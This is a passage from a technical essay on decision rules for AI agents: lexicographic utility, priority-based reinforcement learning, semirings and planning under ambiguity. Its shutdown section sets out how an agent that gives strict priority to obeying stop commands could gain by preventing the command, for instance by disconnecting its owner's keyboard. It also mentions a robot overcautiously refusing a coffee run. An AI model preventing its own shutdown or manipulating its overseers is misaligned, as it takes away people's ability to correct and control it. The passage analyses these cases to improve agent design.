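Together with independence, the axiom also determines how the agent compares two risky lotteries. Suppose A is safe with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.98. Both include at least a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and independence lets the agent ignore this shared part. The rest of A is safe, but the rest of B still includes some chance of disaster, so A is better whatever the rewards. If A and B are equally likely to be safe, removing the shared chance of disaster leaves only safe outcomes, and the agent compares what remains by expected utility.

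Vectors with two components are therefore enough. A safe outcome with ordinary utility v gets the vector (0, v), and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A lottery that gives a safe outcome with probability α, and has expected utility v when it does, gets (α − 1, αv).

Suppose a serious fault after immediate installation destroys the owner's files, but neither testing nor waiting puts them at risk. On belief A, installing has the value (−0.1, 7.8), testing (0, 6.4) and waiting (0, 5), so the agent tests. On belief B, the values are (−0.5, 3.2), (0, 4.7) and (0, 5), so it waits. Raising the utility of a sound update from 10 to 10,000 would change neither choice.

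### Lexicographic Markov decision processes

An agent that acts many times needs a utility for whole sequences of events. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Shakerinava and colleagues replace its numerical rewards with events and add an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, after any event, the agent either ranks the possible continuations as it would have without the event or considers them all equally good, in which case the event effectively ends the run.

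They prove that the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then has the form

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. Γ(e) has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, unless e ends the run, in which case every entry is zero. The proof uses the fact that if e doesn't affect the ranking of continuations, then u(τ) and u(e·τ) describe the same preferences, so they can differ only by a change that Hausner's theorem allows.

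With a single kind of disaster, the formula for an ordinary event becomes

$$u_1(e\cdot\tau)=u_1(\tau),\qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau)=(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau),$$

where r(e) is now a single number and γ(e) is a discount factor. The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A reward therefore counts only in proportion to the chance that the run stays safe to the end, and rewards from a run that ends in disaster count for nothing.

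Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes four moves on a small grid. Each move out of a green, red or blue cell has a 0.1 probability of disaster, while moves out of grey cells are safe and earn rewards. Suppose the green, red and blue cells lie side by side in that order, with grey cells at both ends. Suppose also that each move out of a grey cell on the left earns 1 and each move out of one on the right earns 10, without discounting.

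An agent that starts on green and goes left makes one risky move and three safe ones. The safe moves are worth (0, 3). The risky move before them gives 0.9 × (0, 3) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (−0.1, 2.7). If the agent goes right, it makes three risky moves and one safe one. Working backwards from (0, 10), we get (−0.1, 9), then (−0.19, 8.1), then (−0.271, 7.29).

| Start | Direction | Risky moves | Probability of safety | Value | Choice |
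|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | left | 1 | 0.9 | (−0.1, 2.7) | left |
| Green | right | 3 | 0.729 | (−0.271, 7.29) | |
| Red | left | 2 | 0.81 | (−0.19, 1.62) | |
| Red | right | 2 | 0.81 | (−0.19, 16.2) | right |

From green, the agent gives up the larger reward for safety. From red, both directions are equally safe, so it goes where the reward is larger. It has to track both numbers to make these choices.

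A *policy* tells the agent which action to take in each state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that never randomizes and never changes over time is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic processes with finitely many states and actions keep this property. The agent first finds the actions in each state that are best for the top goal and deletes the rest. It then does the same for each lower goal in turn, choosing only among the actions that remain.

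The proof assumes that every number on the diagonal of Γ is below 1, so that events matter less the further away they are. For the safety level that number is 1, because a disaster tomorrow is as bad as one today. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the case that motivates the paper. This gap is harmless when runs have a fixed maximum length, as on the grid, and the state includes the number of moves left, because the agent can then work backwards from the end as in the table.

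### Penalties and constraints

Designers more often handle safety with a penalty or a constraint. A penalty subtracts λ times the risk from the expected utility, for some fixed λ. Under a constraint, the agent maximizes expected utility while keeping the risk below a limit δ. In the update example, under belief A, installing has a 10 per cent risk to the files and an expected utility of 7.8, while testing has no risk and an expected utility of 6.4.

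| Method | Rule | Choice on belief A |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | maximize expected utility minus λ times risk | install if λ is below 14, test if it is above |
| Constraint | maximize expected utility with a risk of at most 5 per cent | toss a coin between installing and testing |
| Lexicographic | minimize risk, then maximize expected utility | test |

The penalty can stop working if the payoffs change. On the grid, a penalty of 1,000 for disaster would keep the agent on the left only while a safe move on the right earned less than about 238.

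The constrained agent tosses a coin because this brings its risk up to the 5 per cent it is allowed, with an expected utility of 7.1. The right choice can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. If half the machines in its care can take the update without any risk, it can always install on the risky half too, because the average risk across all the machines is only 5 per cent. If every machine is risky, it has to toss the coin.

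Shakerinava and colleagues attribute such behaviour to constraints violating independence as well as continuity. In the update example, the constrained agent must choose testing over installing, because installing exceeds the risk limit. If each option is replaced by an even chance of that option or waiting, the mixture with installing has a risk of exactly 5 per cent, which the constraint permits, and an expected utility of 6.4, against 5.7 for the mixture with testing. The agent's preference therefore reverses, although both options changed in the same way.

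A risk limit of zero gives the same result as lexicographic utility if some option has no risk. If every option carries some risk, no option meets the limit, but a lexicographic agent can still pick the safest one.

### The instruction to stop

Benavoli and colleagues apply strict priority to the shutdown problem, which Thornley approaches through gaps in preference. In their model, the agent chooses a task and whether to keep running. They want an agent that never blocks a stop command or stops itself without one. They also require that its ranking of tasks doesn't depend on whether it stops, and that its preference about stopping doesn't depend on the task.

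The last requirement implies that utility is the sum of one term for stopping and one for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the agent can then meet the other requirements only if the stopping term depends on the command, which in effect gives the agent a bonus for obeying it. For a single task, any bonus larger than the difference between the best and worst task results is enough.

A finite bonus for obeying a stop command doesn't give obedience strict priority, because the combined value of several tasks can exceed it. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30. If disobeying lets the agent finish three tasks, it earns 90, so the agent stops. If disobeying lets it finish four, it earns 120, so the agent keeps working. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 60, so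 an obedient agent would no longer prefer a task worth 60 to one worth 30.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each action a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the agent does as the command requires and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total utility of the tasks. Stopping has the value (1, 0) and finishing four tasks against orders has (0, 120), so the agent stops, and it would still stop if there were four million tasks. When nobody has told it to stop, the first number is 1 if it keeps running, and the agent ranks tasks as usual.

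Learning this structure from examples of human choices is risky. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted the agent to stop, a learner will adopt whichever choice was more common. It will then either resist every shutdown or try to cause one. Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build in the preference about stopping and learn only the utility of tasks.

Their result assumes that the agent knows what the command is and that human error affects only the second place. Under these assumptions, their earlier conclusions about when a machine defers to a person also apply to the choice of tasks. A more serious limitation is that the model takes the command as given. Suppose the agent expects its owner to tell it to stop this evening. If it lets her, it gets (1, 0). If it first disconnects her keyboard, no command arrives, and it gets (1, 120) because it keeps running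 without disobeying her. An agent that gives strict priority to obeying commands therefore has a reason to prevent them. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. The designer could add a ban on such interference to the first place, but interference comes in degrees, and an agent is rarely certain that an action will have no effect on what its owner can do.

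### When small risks crowd out everything else

Suppose one act is safe with probability 0.9999991 and earns a reward of 1. Another is safe with probability 0.999999 and earns 1,000,000. The difference in safety is one in ten million, yet a lexicographic agent that ranks safety above reward must choose the first act.

If the quantity ranked first is a probability, exact ties are rare. Almost anything an agent does slightly changes the chance of some disaster, so the lower goals may never affect its choices. The agent also cannot measure such small differences. To estimate a risk of one in a million with a standard error of one in ten million, it would need about a hundred million trials. With fewer, estimation errors would determine its choices. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot with an absolute rule against killing may refuse to drive out for coffee because every car journey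 has some chance of a fatal accident.

The objection rules out giving strict priority to the probability of avoiding a disaster, at least for an agent that does ordinary work. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. The owner's rule about her files is probably not one of them, since she switches the computer on every day even though doing so puts the files at slight risk.

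A common remedy is *slack*, the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best result on a higher goal. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that allows slack for each objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes a similar procedure for planning routes. At each level, the planner keeps only the actions whose cost is within ε of the lowest and passes them to the next level. With a slack of one in a million, both acts in the example above pass the safety comparison, and the agent chooses the one with the reward of 1,000,000.

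Slack reintroduces problems that strict priority avoids. Suppose there are three ways to install the update, with a slack of one in a million.

| Way of installing | Risk to the files, per million | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 2 |
| Third | 1.6 | 3 |

If all three are available, the agent keeps the first and second and chooses the second. If the first is missing, the second becomes the safest, the third falls within the slack, and the agent chooses the third. The rule is therefore menu-dependent. Comparing the options two at a time is worse, because the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. The permitted risks can also add up. An agent that accepts an extra risk of one in a million at each of 100,000 decisions accepts a total risk of almost 10 per cent.

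A fixed threshold avoids the cycle and the menu dependence. The agent treats all risks below, say, five in a million as equally good and ranks higher risks strictly. But this violates independence in the same way a constraint does, because mixing a risky option with a safe one can bring the combined risk under the threshold. For most goals that involve probabilities, a threshold for the whole run still seems the best compromise, since the owner can understand the number and the agent can add up the risk it has taken.

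The other remedy is to reserve strict priority for commands that leave little room for doubt. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an instruction to stop is much clearer than "do not kill", and that designers can prepare for its consequences. When an aircraft's autopilot switches off, for example, a qualified pilot takes over. This reply is convincing as long as the top-priority goal concerns something the agent itself does. "Stop when told" then has only two values, and nearly all acts on an ordinary day get the better one, so the agent can get on with its other tasks. If the designer instead gives priority to the probability that every copy of the agent has stopped, the problem of small risks returns.

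### Learning to follow an order of priority

Researchers began studying reinforcement learning with lexicographic goals in the 1990s. In 2022 Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate published a family of algorithms for it, with proofs of convergence. Some of the algorithms learn how good each action is for each goal and filter the actions in order of priority. Others adjust the policy directly.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the first approach for an agent that has to follow norms. The agent learns a separate estimate of future results for each goal. An action that violates a norm scores −1, so the agent first picks the actions with the fewest expected violations. It then compares these by their compliance with norms it has judged defeated, and only after that by reward. This method is simple to program, but the agent has to compare all its actions one by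 one, which is impossible when it chooses from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the policy directly. For each goal, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would improve that goal fastest. It then changes the parameters in the direction closest to the lowest goal's gradient, among those that don't make any higher goal worse. If the gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for speed is (−1, 1), the parameters move along (0, 1), which improves speed and leaves safety unchanged. Each update uses only the top few goals, and the algorithm picks how many at random, so that lower goals don't dominate early training.

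They tested the method on a point that moves around a map. Its priorities are to stay on the map, to avoid an obstacle and to reach a goal behind the obstacle. The comparison included the 2022 method and the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), which Tercan and Prabhu proposed in 2024. The table gives average scores over ten training runs of a million steps each. A score of 0 for the obstacle means the point never entered it.

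| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues' method | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random selection | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full version of LPPG-RL learned to go around the obstacle. With two goals behind the obstacle, this version reached both, and it took a different route when the experimenters swapped the goals' priorities. The 2022 method still hit the obstacle, and LPA reached only the first goal reliably.

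By a strictly lexicographic standard, however, LPPG-RL came last in the table, because its score on the top goal was 98 rather than 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing two points to random exploration during training and count the goal as met. That is sensible, but it depends on setting a threshold below 100 for meeting the goal. LPPG-RL also scored lower on the top goal in a test with a simulated humanoid robot, whose priorities were, in order, to stay upright, move forward and save effort. It scored 543 for staying upright, compared with 571 for PPO, which maximized a weighted sum of the goals, although this difference is small relative to the variation between runs. LPPG-RL did better than PPO on the other two goals, scoring 108 instead of 62 for moving forward and reducing effort from 27 to 16.

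Some agents can't learn by trial and error because a mistake would do real harm. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such agents on recorded data. The first phase minimizes a measure of safety violations, and the second maximizes reward while keeping that measure below a fixed threshold, with a penalty that grows whenever the measure is too high. A version for several kinds of violation handles them in order, so a car can put avoiding collisions before obeying traffic rules. On standard tests with simulated robots and cars, the method had fewer violations and performed better than constraint-based methods.

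Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much data the method needs. The amount grows with the fourth power of the number of steps the agent looks ahead and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so looking twice as far ahead takes sixteen times as much data, and halving the error takes four times as much. The proof assumes that the recorded data cover every situation the new policy is likely to reach. If an owner's records contain no case in which an update destroyed her files, the bound does not protect her against that outcome.

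Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use a set of specialist models to teach a language model priorities. They trained a model of about 30 billion parameters to solve mathematical problems. The goals, in order of priority, were a correct answer, correct reasoning, checking the work, avoiding wasted steps and concision. The training program checks each answer against these goals in order. The specialist for the first goal that an answer fails corrects that answer, and an answer that passes every check stays as it is. The program also removes any part of a correction that conflicts with a specialist for a higher goal.

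With four specialists, the trained model kept about 90 per cent of their gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57 per cent for the next best method. With only two specialists, the trained model kept all of the gains on the higher goals and achieved 46.9 per cent of the possible gain in conciseness. Here too, an answer is checked against a lower goal only if it reaches the pass marks for the higher ones. For a goal with a continuous score, an answer passes if it scores at least as well as the average of the model's attempts at the same problem. If only a perfect score counted as a pass, few answers would be checked for conciseness.

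Jang and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic that doesn't guarantee the best lexicographic policy. Losing a tenth of the gain in accuracy may be acceptable in a mathematics assistant, but a stop instruction that fails one time in ten is not. Training can make the update agent more likely to respect its owner's priorities. For the few commands that must always come first, such as a stop command, the designer should also write an ordinary program, outside the learned model, that checks for them before carrying out any action the model proposes.

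## Applying the rule to a sequence of decisions

The update agent rarely makes just one decision. It can ask for more information, act on the reply and decide again when the next update arrives. A rule that ranks single acts well may fail over several steps, because the agent may start the plan it judges best and then abandon it halfway. With some rules, the agent must also compare every plan to find the best one. Whether these problems arise depends on how ⊗, ⊕ and the order on values interact.

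### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose the agent holds belief B, on which waiting is the best immediate act, with an expected utility of 5. It can first ask the vendor's support desk whether the update is sound or faulty on its hardware, which lowers its utility by 0.5. Using *dynamic programming*, the agent solves the last decision first. If the reply is "sound", it installs the update and gets 10. If the reply is "faulty", the probability of a serious fault rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, so it waits and gets 5. The agent then treats each later decision as an outcome with a known value. Asking has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the agent asks.

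This method avoids comparing whole plans. With five decisions, three acts at each and two possible replies after each of the first four, a plan has to name an act for 31 situations, so there are 3³¹ plans, about 600 trillion. If each situation depends only on the replies so far, the agent can instead solve 31 small problems. The mathematician Richard Bellman justified this by his principle of optimality. Under this principle, which *Sufficient and necessary conditions for Dynamic Programming in Valuation-Based Systems* (Roca-Lacostena, Cerquides and Pouly, 2015) quotes, whatever the first decision, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the situation it leads to.

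The calculation relies on properties of arithmetic that the GEU template doesn't guarantee. Here ⊗ must be able to join two plausibilities, and a plausibility to a value. For all plausibilities p and q and all values x, y and z, the agent needs:

- *Distributivity*: p ⊗ (x ⊕ y) equals (p ⊗ x) ⊕ (p ⊗ y). The agent can then evaluate a later situation separately and weight the result afterwards.
- *Associativity of ⊗*: (p ⊗ q) ⊗ x equals p ⊗ (q ⊗ x). Weighting a serious fault by 0.625 and then by 0.8 has the same effect as weighting it once by 0.5.
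- *Monotonicity*: if y is at least as high as x, then (p ⊗ y) ⊕ z is at least as high as (p ⊗ x) ⊕ z. Improving a later decision then never makes the whole plan worse.

A designer can easily break distributivity by mixing operations. If ⊗ takes the smaller of two grades and ⊕ adds them, then 2 ⊗ (1 ⊕ 3) is 2, but (2 ⊗ 1) ⊕ (2 ⊗ 3) is 3. The value of a plan would then depend on how the designer divided it into steps.

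If the order leaves some values unranked, the agent has to keep every value that no other value outranks and carry the whole list back to the previous step. The method still works, but the lists may grow long.

Specialists have found it hard to state the exact conditions. Roca-Lacostena and colleagues found counterexamples to a theorem in what was then the most general account of the method, and proved that a new set of conditions is necessary and sufficient. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* uses variable elimination for the backward pass, even when other hostile or cooperative agents make some of the decisions.

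### Semirings

The equations above are the core of an algebraic structure called a *semiring*. It consists of a set with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, and two special elements, **0** and **1**, that meet these requirements:

- ⊕ is associative and commutative, and adding **0** changes nothing.
- ⊗ is associative, multiplying by **1** changes nothing, and multiplying by **0** gives **0**.
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕ from both sides.

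Weng lists the semirings behind the common representations of belief.

| Representation | Scale | ⊕ | ⊗ | **0** | **1** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | real numbers from 0 up | addition | multiplication | 0 | 1 |
| Possibility with numbers | 0 to 1 | maximum | multiplication | 0 | 1 |
| Possibility with grades | ordered grades | maximum | minimum | lowest grade | highest grade |
| Ranking function | whole numbers and ∞ | minimum | addition | ∞ | 0 |

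In the last row, ordinary addition replaces multiplication. If a fault has rank 1, and a serious fault has rank 2 given that there is a fault, then a serious fault has rank 3 overall.

A programmer can write an algorithm once for any semiring and change the scale later. *New Perspectives on Semiring Applications to Dynamic Programming* (Baril, Couceiro and Lagerkvist, 2025) gives the example of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the route with the lowest total weight between every two points of a network. It adds the weights along each route and takes the minimum over routes. If "and" replaces addition and "or" replaces the minimum, the same code finds whether any route connects each pair of points. Some questions need a new semiring. For example, to count the solutions with the lowest total weight, Baril and colleagues combine a semiring for weights with one for counting.

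Weng notes that on a scale from 0 to 1, distributivity restricts ⊕ and ⊗ to addition with multiplication, maximum with an operation similar to multiplication or minimum, or certain mixtures of these. To use other operations and still work backwards from the last decision, a designer needs a partially ordered scale, such as one made up of lists of probabilities.

### Algebraic expected utility

The agent also needs utilities that fit the plausibilities described by the semiring, and Weng builds both from the same scale. As in the possibilistic method based on questions to the owner about gambles, the utility of a consequence is a pair ⟨λ, μ⟩, where λ and μ are the plausibilities of the best and worst outcomes in a gamble as good as that consequence. The pair must satisfy λ ⊕ μ = **1**. One pair ranks at least as high as another if its λ is at least as high and its μ is no higher.

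With probabilities, waiting has the pair ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩. The second number adds nothing, because it is always 1 minus the first. With possibilities or ranks, the second number carries information of its own. The *algebraic expected utility* of an act is

$$\mathrm{AEU}(a)=\bigoplus_{c}\ \mathrm{Pl}(\{s:a(s)=c\})\otimes u(c),$$

where ⊗ and ⊕ apply to each place of the pair separately. This is a GEU template in which the values are again pairs.

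Suppose the agent assigns ranks of 0, 1 and 3 to the three states. The owner considers waiting as good as a gamble in which the best outcome has rank 0 (unsurprising) and the worst has rank 2, so waiting has utility ⟨0, 2⟩. The table gives her answers for the other consequences, with the value of each act in the last column.

| Act | Sound (rank 0) | Minor fault (rank 1) | Serious fault (rank 3) | Value |
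|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | ⟨0, ∞⟩ | ⟨0, 2⟩ | ⟨∞, 0⟩ | ⟨0, 3⟩ |
| Test first | ⟨0, 4⟩ | ⟨0, 3⟩ | ⟨0, 1⟩ | ⟨0, 4⟩ |
| Wait | ⟨0, 2⟩ | ⟨0, 2⟩ | ⟨0, 2⟩ | ⟨0, 2⟩ |

For installing, the second place is the smallest of 0 + ∞, 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, which is 3. The agent tests, because the worst outcome is more surprising in a gamble equivalent to testing than in a gamble equivalent to either alternative.

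Weng derives this rule from conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, restated for plausibilities. He keeps transitivity and continuity but doesn't require completeness. The other conditions are:

- Reduction: a gamble whose prizes are gambles is the same as the single gamble that results from combining the plausibilities with ⊗ and ⊕.
- Non-triviality: two gambles between the best and worst outcomes are equally good only if their plausibilities are the same.
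- Weak independence: replacing one part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the gamble worse.

He also assumes that certain equations on the scale have solutions, as they do in all four semirings in the earlier table. Preferences then satisfy the conditions if and only if AEU represents them under some assignment of pairs. In the proof, continuity gives each consequence an equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence allows each consequence to be replaced by its gamble, and reduction turns the result into a single gamble between best and worst. Comparing any two acts therefore only requires comparing two pairs.

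Dynamic consistency follows because AEU is linear. If a gamble leads to situation π with plausibility λ and to situation π′ with plausibility μ, its value is

$$\mathrm{AEU}([\lambda/\pi,\ \mu/\pi'])=\lambda\otimes \mathrm{AEU}(\pi)\ \oplus\ \mu\otimes \mathrm{AEU}(\pi').$$

The value of the whole depends on each later situation only through that situation's own value. In the example, once the agent learns that there is a fault, a minor fault has rank 0 and a serious fault has rank 2, so installing would then be worth ⟨0, 2⟩. Adding the fault's own rank of 1 gives ⟨1, 3⟩. Combining this with ⟨0, ∞⟩ for a sound update gives ⟨0, 3⟩, as before.

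This guarantee is incomplete when ⊕ is a minimum or maximum. Suppose the vendor will announce whether the update is sound. The plans "test whatever the vendor announces" and "install if it is sound, test if it is faulty" both have the value ⟨0, 4⟩. If an agent chose the first plan and then learned that the update is sound, it would prefer to install. This is the drowning effect again, because the faulty case hides the improvement in the sound case. An agent that works backwards avoids this problem because it picks the best act in every situation, including those that don't affect the total.

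Weng shows that AEU covers expected utility, the optimistic and pessimistic rules of possibility theory, maximin and lexicographic expected utility. It doesn't cover Choquet expected utility, whose measure of belief need not be decomposable. It also doesn't cover maxmin expected utility, because that rule violates weak independence.

### Algebraic Markov decision processes

The lexicographic version of a Markov decision process changes only the rewards. *Algebraic Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Spanjaard and Weng, 2005) generalizes both rewards and beliefs. Rewards come from one semiring and plausibilities from another, and GEU ranks the policies. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the search for the best policy becomes a search for the best path through a graph, and a standard iterative method solves the counterpart of Bellman's equations. The framework allows partial preferences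 as well as complete ones.

An earlier paper, *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996), generalizes the equations more directly. It treats averaging over next states and choosing the best action as separate operators, and the designer can replace either. Replacing the average with the lowest value over the next states gives an agent that plans for the worst case at every step.

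### How maxmin expected utility abandons its own plan

Ellsberg's urn shows what happens without monotonicity. The agent again holds the measures (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3) over red, black and yellow. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins the prize if the ball is yellow. Otherwise, the agent learns that it is not yellow and chooses between betting on red and betting on black. The agent can plan this choice in advance.

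| When the agent compares | Option | Value on each measure | Lower number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Red or yellow | (1/3, 1) | 1/3 |
| Before the draw | Black or yellow | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |
| After "not yellow" | Red | (1/3, 1) | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow" | Black | (2/3, 0) | 0 |

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black if it learns that the ball is not yellow. When it does learn this and updates each measure by Bayes' rule, it prefers red, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Once the agent has ruled out yellow, the prize on yellow no longer makes up for the low probability of black under the second measure.

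Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better formulation removes its conflict with rules other than expected utility. Even if he is right about what rationality requires of people, a program that updates each measure and then maximizes the lowest expected utility will still switch from black to red, so its designer needs a remedy.

### Committing to the plan

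The simplest remedy is resolute choice, in which the agent stores the plan "bet on black if the ball is not yellow" and carries it out. This secures the value of 2/3 that it expected at the start.

The drawback of commitment is that prizes the agent can no longer win affect what it does. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) presents two versions of the urn that differ only in whether yellow pays. If yellow pays nothing, the agent prefers red both before and after the news, so it bets on red. If yellow pays, a committed agent bets on black, even though both versions offer the same bets after the news.

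In economics, *consequentialism* is the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) explains that an agent averse to unknown odds must generally give up either this principle or dynamic consistency. In the experiment, people bet before and after a signal, and most of those who were neutral towards unknown odds satisfied both. Another version of the study, *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism*, points out that policy makers may have reason to drop consequentialism if they care about how a decision came about, as they do in health care. The update agent's owner probably doesn't care about that, but she may well accept losing consequentialism if the agent then keeps to a plan she has approved.

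Commitment also takes a lot of computation. The value of a later choice depends on the rest of the plan, so the agent can't solve each situation separately. In the example with five decisions, it may have to search all 600 trillion plans.

### Foreseeing later choices

An agent that can't bind itself can still predict what it will do. Before the draw, it predicts that it will bet on red, so it values the whole arrangement at 1/3 instead of 2/3. It can still work backwards by first finding its actual choice in each later situation and then taking those choices as given.

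Such an agent will pay to limit its own options. It will give up almost a third of the prize to have its bet fixed on black in advance. It will pay as much to avoid the news, provided it can then place the combined bet on black or yellow. Paying to avoid information is a bad trait in an agent whose job includes gathering it. Foresight makes the most sense when the agent will hand over to a successor that its plans can't control.

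### Rectangular sets of probabilities

The last remedy changes the beliefs. A set of measures is *rectangular* for a given piece of news if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with any members' probabilities given the news. In the urn, the first measure gives "not yellow" probability 1 and gives red probability 1/3 given "not yellow". For the second measure, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1. Making the set rectangular adds the other two combinations to the original pair.

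| Measure over red, black and yellow | Red or yellow | Black or yellow | Red alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1/9, 2/9, 2/3) | 7/9 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Lowest value | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |

The agent now plans to bet on red and does so. But the enlarged set no longer includes the one fact the agent knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red. The agent values a simple bet on red at 1/9, and it no longer makes the second of Ellsberg's common choices, which is to prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The enlarged set also works only for this piece of news, so the agent needs a different set if it might learn "not red" instead.

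In return, the agent can work backwards again. For a Markov decision process, the designer gives each state s and action a its own set P(s, a) of probability measures over the next state. With reward r and discount factor γ, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the basic equation of robust reinforcement learning. It assumes that an imaginary opponent may choose a new measure at each step, even if a single unknown fact governs all of them. Suppose the chance of a fault is the same in two successive weeks but may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A bet on a fault in the first week and a bet against a fault in the second have total expected winnings of one prize, whatever the chance is. Under the equation, without discounting, the two bets are worth 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because the opponent picks 0.1 the first week and 0.9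 the second.

Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, a line of research that builds imprecise probabilities into learning agents, uses decision processes of this kind. One application merges many detailed states into a few coarse ones, so the agent can leave the details unspecified and still have a guaranteed level of performance in the full process. This is useful to a designer who can describe an environment only roughly, though the strength of the guarantee depends on how much the coarse model leaves unspecified. For tasks with a finite horizon, an algorithm computes an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and time.

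For a long-running agent, rectangular sets seem the best default, because the other remedies either require too much computation or make the agent avoid information. Commitment is better for short plans that rely on a known fact, such as the proportion of red balls. The designer can then list the plans and let the owner approve one.

### Possibilistic planners

Possibility theory avoids these problems if the agent works backwards, and it also makes the calculation cheaper. Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams*, built a planner called PPUDD on the optimistic rule. If π(s′ | s, a) is the possibility of reaching state s′, the planner repeatedly calculates

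$$V_{t+1}(s)=\max_{a}\max_{s'}\min\{\pi(s'\mid s,a),\,V_t(s')\},$$

starting from the owner's grade for each state as a final result. If some action leaves the state unchanged, the calculation settles after at most as many rounds as there are states.

Minimum and maximum never produce a grade that wasn't already on the scale, so an agent that can't see the whole state has only finitely many possible beliefs to plan over. With five grades, three hidden states have 5³ − 4³ = 61 possibility distributions, but they have infinitely many probability distributions. Reusing the same grades also lets the program store values compactly in decision diagrams, which merge situations that have the same value. Multiplying and adding probabilities keeps creating new numbers, so fewer situations can be merged. Minimum also distributes over maximum, meaning that the maximum of min(x, y) over all y equals the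 minimum of x and the largest y, so the planner can process one variable at a time.

Drougard and colleagues compared PPUDD with SPUDD, a probabilistic planner that uses the same kind of diagram, on problems where a robot crosses a grid to a goal and may vanish on the way. SPUDD ran out of memory from the sixth problem on, while PPUDD was orders of magnitude faster. The quality of PPUDD's plans depended on the translation from probabilities to possibilities. When the translation made vanishing fully possible, the robot reached its goal about as often as with SPUDD on the problems that SPUDD could solve. When the translation gave full possibility to the more likely result of each move, the robot took more dangerous routes and reached the goal less often, though it got there sooner when it succeeded.

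In a second test, a rover with a noisy sensor had to collect good rock samples. Given the same computing time, PPUDD earned more reward than APPL, an approximate probabilistic planner. But the possibilistic model can't sum rewards, so Drougard and colleagues had to add a counter for the rocks the rover had checked and write new preferences by hand.

PPUDD did much worse in the 2014 international planning competition (Sanner, Grzes and Hoey, 2014, *IPPC Discrete Track Results*). The competition used eight kinds of problem, including traffic lights, lifts and wildfires, with ten instances of each. A score of 1 meant matching the best competitor, and 0 meant doing no better than acting at random or doing nothing.

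| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| PROST 2014 | 0.825 |
| PROST 2011 | 0.769 |
| G-Pack | 0.734 |
| PPUDD, version 1 | 0.373 |
| PPUDD, version 2 | 0.310 |
| LRTDP with decision diagrams | 0.198 |

PPUDD's developers blamed their automatic translation into possibilities, which could produce poor plans when rewards were complex. They also found that many of the harder problems didn't fit into memory even before the planner started. A probabilistic planner that also used decision diagrams scored lowest, so the diagrams may explain part of the gap. PROST instead samples possible futures as it goes.

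The competition supplied exact probabilities and judged planners by total reward, so it favoured planners that could use both. A designer who has good probabilities shouldn't turn them into grades to save time. The rover and robot tests also began with probabilities, so none of these results shows how a possibilistic planner compares when an owner can supply only grades.

### Changing how rewards combine over time

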